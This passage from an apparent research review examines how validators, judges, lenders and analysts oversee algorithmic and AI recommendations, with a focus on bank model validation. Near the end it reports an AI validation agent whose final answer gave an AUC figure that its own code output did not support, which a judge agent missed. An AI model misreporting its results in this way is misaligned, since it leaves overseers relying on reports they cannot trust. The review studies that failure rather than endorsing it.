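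*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that largely avoids this problem. The trial assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited use. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, acceptance rates were within half a percentage point, and reviewers' confidence was almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer.

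In a survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5 percent under the permissive policy. With a 69-point gap in reported use, any large effect on average scores should still have been visible. But if AI help led reviewers to overrate some papers and underrate others, those errors could cancel out in the averages.

The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their text, but not to assess the paper or list its weaknesses, which are the uses that matter most for validation. More than a third of the reviewers reported at least one forbidden use, though most use was for editing and reading. The near-zero effect is therefore good evidence about an AI that explains a model file to a validator, but weak evidence about one that recommends approving the model. None of these conferences randomly showed some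 reviewers an AI's verdict, so they did not measure how a verdict affects expert scores.

Unaided conference reviewers can also catch very little. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organizers had inserted. GPT-4 could find some flaws of this kind. Similarly, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), AI critics caught many more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, some of whom lacked the knowledge their task required. If people find almost nothing on their own, an AI can do little to reduce their independent challenge. A bank should therefore know what its validators find without the AI before attributing missed flaws to its influence.

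### Findings that reviewers cannot fully check

Experts sometimes endorse an AI's finding without being sure of it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One thought an AI was right that a paper's authors had left out a check, but had not read all of their code and could not rule out that the check was elsewhere in it. Another reported verifying an AI's point with Claude Code, itself an AI tool.

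These are single comments, and both scientists were open about what they had done. But they show why it is hard to review a claim that something is missing. For example, a validator has to search a whole file to confirm that it contains no breakdown of acceptances by group.

### Auditors who discounted the machine

Auditors have shown the opposite of automation bias. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's own estimate of a complex figure. Each auditor received it from either the audit firm's AI system or a human specialist. Auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI, and the difference was larger when the company had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs. Commerford and colleagues attribute the smaller corrections to algorithm aversion.

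In that experiment, auditors who acted on the AI's evidence had to challenge the client's management, and an AI's output is a weaker argument for doing so than a specialist's opinion. Validators would face a similar problem if the AI reported 45 defaults where the bank's model had predicted 20 and the developers disputed the comparison. They might ask for a smaller change than if a colleague had found the gap.

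An approval recommendation creates no such conflict, because it agrees with the developers and lets the launch go ahead. The same validator could therefore be too sceptical of the AI's warnings and too trusting of its reassurance. Commerford and colleagues tested only the scepticism towards warnings. Their experiment also predates ChatGPT, and auditors who now use language models every day may discount them less. If the pattern holds in banks, validators' overrides would mostly remove correct findings, and a high override rate would be a poor sign of independence.

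### Checking an AI's answer with AI help

The two studies in *Confirmation bias* come closest to testing errors of commission, because participants had to decide whether an AI's conclusion was right. In the first, 192 online workers answered two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone and then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. The researchers gave each person four questions, chosen so that the AI's own answer was right on three, and told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct.

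Accuracy rose from 55 percent to 71 percent, still below the AI's 75 percent. Participants' odds on the AI's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the AI was wrong, and 72 of them (about 38 percent) ended up with the correct answer, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

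Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both options. This made no difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs repeating. A bank could similarly ask an AI for the best case against approving a model as well as the case for it.

In the second study, the researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-generated questions to help them check the answer. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent. Both groups scored slightly below the 75 percent they would have scored by copying the AI.

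After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who earned an extra $15 for most questions they answered correctly.

This is a serious concern for validation, because an AI draft may contain dozens of true statements that are easy to confirm. A validator could verify the sample size, the bin edges and the score formula, and become more convinced that the scorecard deserves approval. None of those checks covers the segment where defaults were more than twice the prediction. The validator would be spending time on points the AI already got right, so narrowed attention and acceptance of the verdict would reinforce each other.

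The list of questions may have failed because it was poor. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of its questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people worked without AI and averaged 73 percent, but their results varied much more. The best two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answer. With only ten people, that could be luck. It could also mean that seeing the answer makes strong researchers perform closer to the AI's level, which would hurt a bank whose best validators find problems that everyone else misses.

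*Confirmation bias* also may explain an earlier, more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people with an AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Based on a new analysis of the data, participants may have done well on factual questions by answering those they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. If so, their advantage came from knowledge the AI lacked rather than from skill at spotting its mistakes. Validators also know things the AI doesn't, such as that the bank is about to offer the product in a new region. Their advantage will shrink as banks give the AI more of that information, unless validators can also find faults in its reasoning.

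### How closely these tasks resemble validation

| | Reviewers | Known faults | Time | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Developers, short programs | 48 planted | About an hour per program | None outside the study |
| Studies at the three conferences | Researchers, new papers | None in the papers reviewed | Weeks | Real publication decisions |
| *Confirmation bias*, first study | Online workers, unfamiliar subjects | AI wrong on one question in four | About 7 minutes per question | Fee, possible small bonus |
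| *Confirmation bias*, second study | Freelancers, unfamiliar subjects | AI wrong on one question in four | About 20 minutes per question | Fee, bonus for some |
| Model validation | Specialists, a model file | Normally none | Weeks | Loans, capital and the validator's standing |

The code experiment deserves the most weight, despite its small size, because it was the only one to combine professional reviewers, planted faults and a group without AI. Its main result is about errors of omission. The evidence on errors of commission comes from people judging subjects they did not know, who were less likely to recognize a wrong answer than a validator reading about credit risk.

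Tufano and colleagues used programs of 75 to 528 lines, which the developers could read in full within the hour. A validator can rarely read a whole model file that closely, even with weeks available, so the AI's findings might influence where a validator looks more than they influenced where the developers looked.

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted faults, so developers who searched beyond its findings had a good chance of discovering something. Current models miss far fewer, so developers have less reason to do so. No experiment has yet repeated the comparison with an AI that finds nearly every fault but misses a serious one.

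## Field records of people overriding algorithms

Courts, child-welfare agencies and lenders have used algorithmic recommendations for years, and their records show what people did when the consequences were real. Overrides, meaning human decisions that depart from the algorithm's recommendation, are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether they were right. Unlike in an experiment with planted errors, researchers have no list of which recommendations were wrong.

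### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer who overrides exactly those 50 and a careless one who overrides 50 at random both have an override rate of 5 percent, but the careless reviewer catches on average only 2.5 of the wrong recommendations and rejects 47.5 good ones.

The rate combines two quantities:

override rate = (share wrong × catch rate) + (share right × false override rate)

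The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The careful reviewer has a catch rate of 100 percent and a false override rate of zero, while the careless reviewer has a rate of 5 percent on both. Overrides are evidence of real challenge only if the catch rate is clearly higher than the false override rate.

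Trends in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If a better AI made only ten errors per 1,000 recommendations, the careful reviewer's rate would fall to 1 percent, and a manager might mistake that for growing deference. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well. Those reviews should include accepted recommendations, because a count of overrides leaves out the 47.5 wrong ones that the careless reviewer accepted.

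### Judges who returned to their old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the law, using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and judges gradually moved back towards their earlier practice. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also increased.

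The judges followed the scores less closely over time, but we can't tell from this change whether they were wrong to. If a judge detains someone the algorithm rated as low risk, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. The open-source code reviewers moved in the opposite direction, approving more AI-written code over time.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that decision-makers differed in how closely they followed the recommendations. As a result, recommending leniency widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. An average override rate for a whole court, or a whole validation team, would not show these differences.

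*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed the algorithm's recommendations 70 percent of the time. In a separate study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm. A statistical model that used additional information about the cases was better at predicting those judges' decisions, but worse at predicting the decisions of the judges who did less well. The better judges may therefore have been good at picking out relevant facts, although the sample was small.

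### Hotline staff with mistaken risk scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-maltreatment hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. Staff decide whether to "screen in" a call, or send it for investigation. If the estimated risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the call a mandatory screen-in, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the label. The county later discovered that the tool had received wrong inputs for some families because of a technical fault.

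Field records usually don't show which of an algorithm's scores were wrong, but a scoring fault let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) find out. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with those the staff had seen. Staff overrode 34 percent of all mandatory labels and 43 percent of the mistaken ones. They must therefore have overridden less than 34 percent of the correct ones, so they could tell correct labels from mistaken ones to some extent.

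The corrected score is still only the algorithm's estimate. Most of the errors were small, so some mislabeled families probably scored just below the cutoff and may have warranted an investigation anyway.

Staff did better when the displayed score was too low, the error most like a wrong recommendation to approve a model. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, staff screened in roughly the same share no matter how low the displayed score was.

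The hotline staff did much better than the developers who started from ChatGPT's code reviews and found few of the faults it had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff had access to the original call and to the county's records, which still contained the correct information. The staff had also learned to decide without a score. A validator can open the model file, but the AI has read the same file. The closest equivalent to the phone call might be a conversation with the model's developer, or knowledge of a planned product that the documents don't mention.

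The staff seem to have corrected individual calls without noticing the fault behind them. They saw only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have detected the fault if the tool had also displayed its inputs. A validator who adds a missing segment check to one AI draft could likewise fail to ask whether the AI omits that check from every draft.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences but discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

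### Lenders who adjusted the algorithm

Evidence from lending is stronger because some researchers could randomize who had discretion. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that sold to businesses on credit and relied on a credit platform's machine-learning scores. They gave a random half a slider for adjusting the recommended credit line, while the others continued to see only the machine's figures. Deviations from the recommendation grew by 18 percent more among suppliers with the slider.

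On average, the suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque private firms, which had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other firms, discretion made no detectable difference. Where suppliers competed hard for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained sales. They may have done so deliberately, since a supplier can reasonably accept some risk to win business, but that reasoning would not justify a validator approving a weak scorecard to please the lending department.

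*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm. They had either limited or rich information, and only some saw the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those the people or the algorithm made alone. This is unusual, because people working with AI more often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

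Evaluators who saw the algorithm's rationale did not disagree with it substantially more often, but their overrides were more accurate. They were better at spotting cases where the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict each other. A bank that tracked only the override rate would have seen little sign of this improvement. Contradictions in an AI's reasoning are a useful warning, but checking for them won't reveal what the AI left out.

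The largest recent record of overrides comes from a small-business lender in China. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers approved in 2024. An AI first recommended whether to lend and on what terms. An officer then interviewed the applicant, usually for about 30 minutes, and made the final decision.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
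|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The AI had recommended rejecting 60.9 percent of these loans. The company told Chen and colleagues that officers rarely rejected a loan the AI had approved, so almost all the outright reversals were towards lending. Officers were under pressure to approve many loans, and the company displayed their progress on a large screen in the meeting room. A validation team could similarly have a high override rate because it approves models the AI would reject, while almost never challenging an AI approval.

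On average, the officers' changes raised profit by 0.2 percent of the amount lent, but they reduced profit on about 43 percent of loans. The changes added more value when officers recorded information the AI lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with repayment. They added less when the officer came from the borrower's hometown or asked for documents the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues treat those requests as a sign of algorithm aversion. In a validator, the same behaviour might be diligence, because rereading the source documents is often the only way to find an error in the AI's summary.

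In July 2024, the lender began evaluating officers equally on their default rates and the number of loans they approved. The change made some overrides more useful, as information about business prospects and family support contributed more to profit and hometown ties did less harm. But the signs of algorithm aversion and fatigue became more costly.

### Alerts about attacks and money laundering

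Security analysts do a job closer to document review. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI that investigated security alerts, drafted a report and recommended a response. Analysts removed the recommendation from 10 of 30 reports that called an alert malicious and from 24 of 40 that called it uncertain. Reports that called an alert benign had no recommendation to remove, so the count of removals cannot show whether analysts noticed any attacks the AI had wrongly called benign.

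Analysts who removed a recommendation still kept a median of 94.2 percent of the AI's draft, compared with 97.2 percent among those who accepted it. The amount of text a validator changes may therefore be a poor indicator of whether the validator disagreed with the conclusion.

Anti-money-laundering teams often measure yield, the share of alerts that turn out to be worth pursuing. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on one month's use of a system that finds suspected money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move funds, and explains each alert in text from a language model. Yield was 89 percent, compared with 61 percent for the older rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The three analysts said the explanations made sorting alerts less mentally demanding.

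Better detection could explain the whole increase. But if yield depends on the analysts' own verdicts, persuasive explanations could also raise it by making analysts more willing to confirm an alert. Only outcomes judged independently of the AI's text could distinguish these two effects.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender can observe repayment only on the loans it makes. The Chinese company could not legally keep data on rejected applicants, so Chen and colleagues had no record of applications that both the AI and the officer turned down. They also had to estimate what each approved loan would have earned on the AI's terms, assuming borrowers would have defaulted at the same rate. Few borrowers failed to repay their principal, partly because of aggressive debt collection, so the results provide little evidence about whether the AI's rejections were justified.

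Banks face the same gap in validation. If a validator overrides an AI approval and the bank drops the scorecard, no loans depend on it, so the objection can't be proved right or wrong. Later defaults may expose a mistake when the validator accepts the approval, so over time a bank would collect more evidence of missed defects than of needless objections. It could partly correct this by running rejected models on later borrowers without using the results in lending decisions.

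*Second Opinions* studies the online lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Reviewers set higher interest rates than the algorithm did for borrowers with identical visible credit profiles, and their adjustments predicted defaults beyond what the algorithm had predicted. The paper attributes this to better screening rather than to higher rates causing defaults, but notes that reviewers may also have been cautious.

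*Rise of the Machines* describes a randomized experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on complex and risky ones. This weakens the common assumption that human judgment is most valuable in the hardest cases, although the experiment did not test overrides.

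### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies also legitimize flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person with the final say, who can then take the blame. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

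*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, likewise warns that mandated oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. It treats the reviewers' success rate as a quantity to measure or an assumption to state openly. Some financial regulators have similar doubts about keeping a human in the loop.

Officials can also use an algorithm to make their own decisions look legitimate. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, who selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions. A validator under pressure to approve a model could cite a favourable AI recommendation in the same way.

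The cases of the hotline staff, the suppliers with sliders and the loan evaluators are the best evidence against Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, because in each one human discretion corrected some of the algorithm's errors. But they do not answer the objection about legitimacy. Nobody knew beforehand that the oversight would work, and a rule requiring a human signature would have looked the same if the oversight had failed.

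The favourable cases also depended on people having information or experience of their own. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well as those who learned to screen calls without it. Banks will face the same question when they hire validators who have never reviewed a model without an AI draft.

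## Surveys and cases from bank validation teams

Banks publish little about how their validators work, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of the managers who run validation teams. These surveys cover both validating AI models, such as testing a customer chatbot, and using AI to validate models, such as having an AI draft the review of a credit scorecard. They contain far more about validating AI models, which doesn't necessarily involve receiving an AI approval recommendation.

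### Human review that few banks measure

The trade publication Risk.net surveyed 44 banks for its 2026 study of model risk management. About one in five banks uses tools to monitor whether its human-in-the-loop controls for generative AI are effective, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. They include two challenger banks and four of the six respondents that regulators class as global systemically important banks, meaning their failure could damage the world's financial system. These two challengers and four global banks track measures such as hit rates, escalations and error detection, while others rely on judgment. If these six banks make up the whole fifth, only about 30 banks answered this question.

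Error detection is the same as the catch rate on AI misses only if the bank knows about the errors that the reviewer overlooked. The controls in the study cover all kinds of generative AI, so the six banks may be measuring people who check customer letters and not their validators.

Many banks would struggle to reconstruct what a reviewer saw. A third keep no logs for their generative AI models, according to *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*, WatersTechnology's article on the same study. Roughly half keep logs but use them mainly for audits or to investigate problems after they occur. Only one firm, a specialist European lender, records and reviews all the prompts and outputs of its generative AI in production. Without the AI's original draft, a bank cannot tell which findings the validator added to it.

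Banks depend heavily on human review to control AI. The Model Validation Consortium of ProSight, a US financial industry association, ran its annual survey before the agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April (ProSight, 2026). Human-in-the-loop review was the most common AI control, used by 71 percent of respondents. Only 22 percent tested whether outputs were reasonable, and 10 percent measured how often the AI made things up. The survey summary does not give the number of respondents.

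Some of the AI that validators use may never have been validated. In the ProSight survey, 59 percent of respondents said their institutions list AI systems separately from other models, up from 14 percent a year earlier, and 42 percent said they never validate the systems on the separate list. Most banks also skipped validation for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by classifying it as a productivity tool, according to the Risk.net opinion article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were exceptions. A validator at a bank that skipped validation could therefore draft findings with an assistant that no colleague has tested for that purpose.

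The two activities overlap when a bank uses one AI to test another. Almost a third of the banks in the Risk.net study have partly automated the testing of generative AI models, and *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* describes using one language model to grade another's answers. Few lenders use this method to approve a model without human sign-off. At the rest, someone still has to decide how far to trust the grades, much as a validator does with an AI recommendation. The survey figure covers chatbots and similar systems, so it doesn't show how many banks let an AI assess a credit scorecard.

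### How validators use AI

The most direct evidence comes from Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), which surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa between July and September 2025. It put its AI questions only to the 67 percent that use AI or machine learning models. Of these, 40 percent also use AI in model risk work, or about 23 banks, roughly a quarter of the full sample.

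Common uses were report writing, coding and administrative tasks such as taking minutes. Deloitte does not list recommending approval among them. Report writing comes closest, because a validator's report includes the findings, their severity and the proposed decision. Model risk work also includes maintaining the bank's list of models and writing its policies, so fewer than 23 banks may use AI in validation.

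Deloitte separately asked about automation in validation, a broader category that includes scripted tests with no AI in them.

| Validation task | Banks that have automated it | Banks that expect more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | 44% | 55% |
| Data preparation | 26% | 53% |
| Report writing | 14% | 52% |

So far, banks have mostly automated tasks whose results a validator can rerun and compare. The gap between current use and expected growth is widest for report writing, which is harder to check.

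Published accounts of AI in credit-model validation, such as the one on the crew of AI agents built at Discover, mostly describe the tools. No bank appears to have published how often its validators reject an AI's recommendation or how many defects they find that the AI missed.

Claims about the time saved come largely from firms that advise banks on these projects. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that automation reduces validation time by 30 to 50 percent and suggests that AI could reduce it further, but gives no source for the range. The article also reports a survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, in which 4 percent of European banks had built dedicated tools for validating generative AI. Most of the survey's percentages would fit a sample of 28 banks, in which 4 percent is one bank.

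Banks in the Deloitte survey were less enthusiastic about the results of automation. Twenty-six percent said it had significantly improved the efficiency of validation, 38 percent reported a slight improvement and 36 percent saw no effect. For accuracy, 21 percent reported a significant improvement, 31 percent a slight one and 48 percent no effect. McKinsey's range could still be right for the banks that automate most thoroughly, but it is a poor forecast for a typical bank. Deloitte also sells advice on model risk, so it has little reason to exaggerate the number of disappointed banks.

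The answers about accuracy deserve less weight than those about efficiency. A manager can see whether reports arrive sooner, but usually learns of a missed defect only when the model fails, if at all.

### More models for the same staff

Validators have other work to fill any time they save. Risk.net's summary page for its study, *Model risk*, reports that banks are giving their model risk teams a growing AI workload on flat resources. Some teams oversee only 25 to 74 models, while one of the largest US banks has between 2,500 and 4,999. According to *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks also complained that they spend scarce staff time validating models of limited importance.

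Other surveys had broadly similar results. In McKinsey's, the annual number of validations had risen by more than 10 percent, and about 80 percent of banks expected more models to need validation in the coming year. ProSight's respondents, at banks of all sizes, said they had fewer staff than they would ideally have. Moody's, which sells software for managing models, also expects the number of models to keep growing. Its article, *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, draws on a separate survey it ran with Risk.net in January and February 2026.

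The summary of Deloitte's report describes the number of models as stable since 2023 at banks of every size, but the body describes a large increase at large banks.

If the number of validations grows by 10 percent a year and the team stays the same size, a 30 percent saving in time per validation disappears in less than four years, and a 50 percent saving in about seven. After that, validators would be as busy as before but have less practice at doing the work themselves.

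### Challenge before AI

Even before they had AI, validators did not always challenge models effectively. They have always started from the developer's own file, which can anchor them as an AI draft can, and they work for banks that want to use the models. In *Regulatory blitz weakening model risk management, say banks*, an older Risk.net article, one practitioner complained of "a tremendous focus on form and not much focus on substance", with people producing a lot of reports and paperwork. This is weak evidence about validation quality because the complaint came from an industry subject to the rules, but it does suggest that polished reports could hide superficial reviews long before language models could write them.

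ProSight's figures on outside vendors show that a validator may identify a problem and still have little influence. When a vendor's model fails the bank's requirements for documentation, validation or testing, 54 percent of respondents issue a validation finding, but only 14 percent stop using the vendor. Ninety-six percent said their institutions had ended no vendor relationships over such deficiencies in the past three years. Building a replacement can cost too much, so the bank keeps the model and records the objection.

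### The London Whale model

The best-documented failure of validation at a large bank happened at JPMorgan in 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives in London. Other traders called its trader the London Whale because his positions were so big. The bank limited the portfolio's risk partly by capping its value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty.

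In January 2012, the portfolio pushed both the investment office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. At the end of the month, the bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the office, approved a new VaR model that the office had been developing. The new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach, according to the March 2013 report on the trades by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The traders kept adding to their positions. The bank withdrew the model in May, and the portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

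JPMorgan's management task force found in its own January 2013 account that the reviewers had concentrated on the model's method and on test results that the investment office supplied. They required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's estimates with actual gains and losses. They did not compare the new model's results with the old one's because they reasoned that a more sophisticated model should be more accurate. A comparison would have shown them that the new model halved the VaR of the same portfolio.

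The reviewers did notice that staff calculated VaR by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, a serious weakness that they called "error prone". They approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation, but nobody checked whether the office had done so.

The bank later found an error in those spreadsheets. A formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 divided by 105, or 9.5 percent, but the formula gives 10 divided by 210, or 4.8 percent. The error halved every measured movement, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

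The investment office had pressed for a quick decision. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work as a result and may have become more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

The task force consisted of the bank's own managers, who had reasons to present the failure as a series of lapses they could now correct. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the filing that announced the report, warns that others might focus on different facts or draw different conclusions. A board committee conducted its own interviews and agreed with the substance of the report. The Senate investigators, who had less reason to spare the bank, put more emphasis on how conveniently the new model ended the breach. But both accounts describe a hurried adoption, manual data entry and calculation errors, which are the points that matter most for validation.

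The Model Review Group was independent in the usual sense, because it did not report to the people who wanted the model. But it still relied on their test results and accepted an argument that favoured approval. An AI recommendation would have given it another source of ready-made results and another argument for approving.

An AI might also have prevented part of the failure. A deterministic test that recalculated VaR from the written formula would have exposed the division error, and a current language model with access to the spreadsheets would have had a good chance of spotting it. The language model could also have compared the new VaR model with the old one in minutes. But an AI that read only the office's documents could just as easily have repeated the claim that a more sophisticated model needs no comparison.

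The spreadsheet warning also shows a limit of the catch rate. The reviewers' discovery of the manual process counts as a catch even though it changed nothing. To know whether its validators challenge models, a bank has to record what happened after each finding as well as who made it.

One notorious case is not enough to estimate how often validators fail. It became public because the losses were enormous, while the Senate wrote no report on reviewers who stopped a bad model that year.

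### What practitioners expect

Practitioners disagree about whether AI will free scarce experts to challenge models or reduce them to signing off on its work. *Bot's job?*, another Risk.net article, reports that some quantitative analysts doubt AI can do the crucial work of validation, while supervisors cautiously welcome its use.

The optimists can point to the shortage of validators and to the 64 percent of banks in Deloitte's survey that saw at least a slight gain in efficiency. They can also point to questions that a test script is unlikely to raise. *From gatekeeper to coach*, Risk.net's overview of its 2026 study, describes a model risk manager at a large bank that had moved its credit decisions to opaque machine learning models. The manager raised an awkward question, because fair lending rules require banks to tell declined applicants why they were turned down. Experts who spend less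 time rebuilding models have more time to think of such questions. However, none of the surveys shows that they use the time this way, and an obvious alternative is for banks to use it for the growing number of validations.

In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, proposes that banks formally validate generative AI systems before using them, but still regards keeping a human in the loop as the most important control against fabricated output. He based the proposals on testing but did not publish the results, citing confidentiality. His view of human review is therefore an experienced insider's opinion, unsupported by a measured detection rate.

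Some people fear that validators will sign off on AI recommendations without checking them, and there is better evidence of how this could happen than that it has happened. Developers who started from an AI's code review found few of the faults it had missed, and JPMorgan's reviewers relied on supplied results when they were short of time. According to the Risk.net study, most banks have no formal measure that would show whether validators are checking less. But no public case appears to show a bank validator approving a flawed model because an AI recommended it. Such a case would be hard to recognize at a bank that keeps no record of the AI's draft.

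Hiring may matter more in the long run than either side's view of today's validators. 4most, a consultancy that sells outsourced validation, writes in Consultancy.eu's *The evolving economics of model risk management in financial services* that validation teams are hiring fewer graduates and outsourcing more work to firms like itself. It attributes this partly to automation and partly to demand for experience in newer fields such as generative AI. 4most benefits from this trend and gives no figures. If it is right, though, banks are relying more on the judgment of senior validators while training fewer people who could later replace them.

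## Tests of AI systems that validate models

Deferring to an AI approval recommendation does more harm when the AI often misses defects, particularly those the model's developer also missed. Banks have not published detection rates for the AI tools their validators use. Public work on using AI to validate models consists mainly of a demonstration and a test that no one has yet run on an AI, so most of the evidence on AI reviewers' errors comes from other fields.

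### A crew's report on a credit model

In a demonstration at Discover, Okpala and colleagues built one crew of AI agents to develop models and another to validate them. One of the models predicted loan defaults using a public dataset of 32,581 loans. A person gave each validation task to an agent and could send the work back.

The compliance agent found that the documentation closely followed the modelling guide, which an AI had written for the demonstration. The replication agent retrained the model with the developers' settings and matched their accuracy of 93.4 percent. The conceptual soundness agent ranked the model's inputs by importance and judged the ranking consistent with knowledge of lending. When the outcomes agent altered the test data, precision (the share of predicted defaulters who did default) fell from 97 to 52 percent.

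The model's second most important input was the loan's grade, which a lender normally assigns after assessing the borrower, so the model may partly have reproduced an earlier credit decision. An experienced validator would probably have asked about this, but the agent treated the grade's importance as reassuring. A judge agent then reviewed the crew's work and praised it. The published part of its assessment includes no verdict on whether a bank should use the model.

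The person had to step in twice. The replication agent's code crashed, and the outcomes agent altered the data but did not run the model on them. Both failures were obvious, because one produced an error message and the other produced no results.

A third problem, much easier to miss, involved the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. For one set of altered data, the code's output gives an AUC of 0.766, but the outcomes agent's final answer gives 0.823, which the output lists under a different test. The person ended the task without correcting the figure, and the published part of the judge's assessment does not mention the discrepancy. It could be a copying mistake made while preparing the paper, but Okpala and colleagues write that they checked every output by running the code themselves. A validator reading only the final answer would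 have had no reason to doubt the number.

Another of Okpala and colleagues' models predicted card approvals with about 99.9 percent accuracy, and its top inputs included phone ownership and family size. Validators usually suspect from such a result that the data contain the answer in some form. But Okpala and colleagues concluded that the model had captured the patterns well, because its accuracy barely fell on altered data. They describe no check for leaked answers in this model, although they did find a leak in another team's published fraud model.

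The paper compares the development crew's models with public solutions and with standard software that builds models automatically. It does not compare the validation crew with anything, and the crew had no planted faults to find. A script can replicate a model, rank its inputs and distort its data, so the demonstration cannot show whether the agents found anything scripts would have missed.

### Crediting an AI only for what scripts miss

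Ahmadi Achachlouei designed a three-arm test to answer that question. P0 is the bank's current practice. P1 is a fixed workflow without any language model, in which scripted tests are mandatory and only people can approve a model. P2 is the same workflow with one task given to an AI agent. Comparing P1 with P0 measures the gain from better records and scripts, and comparing P2 with P1 measures what the agent adds.

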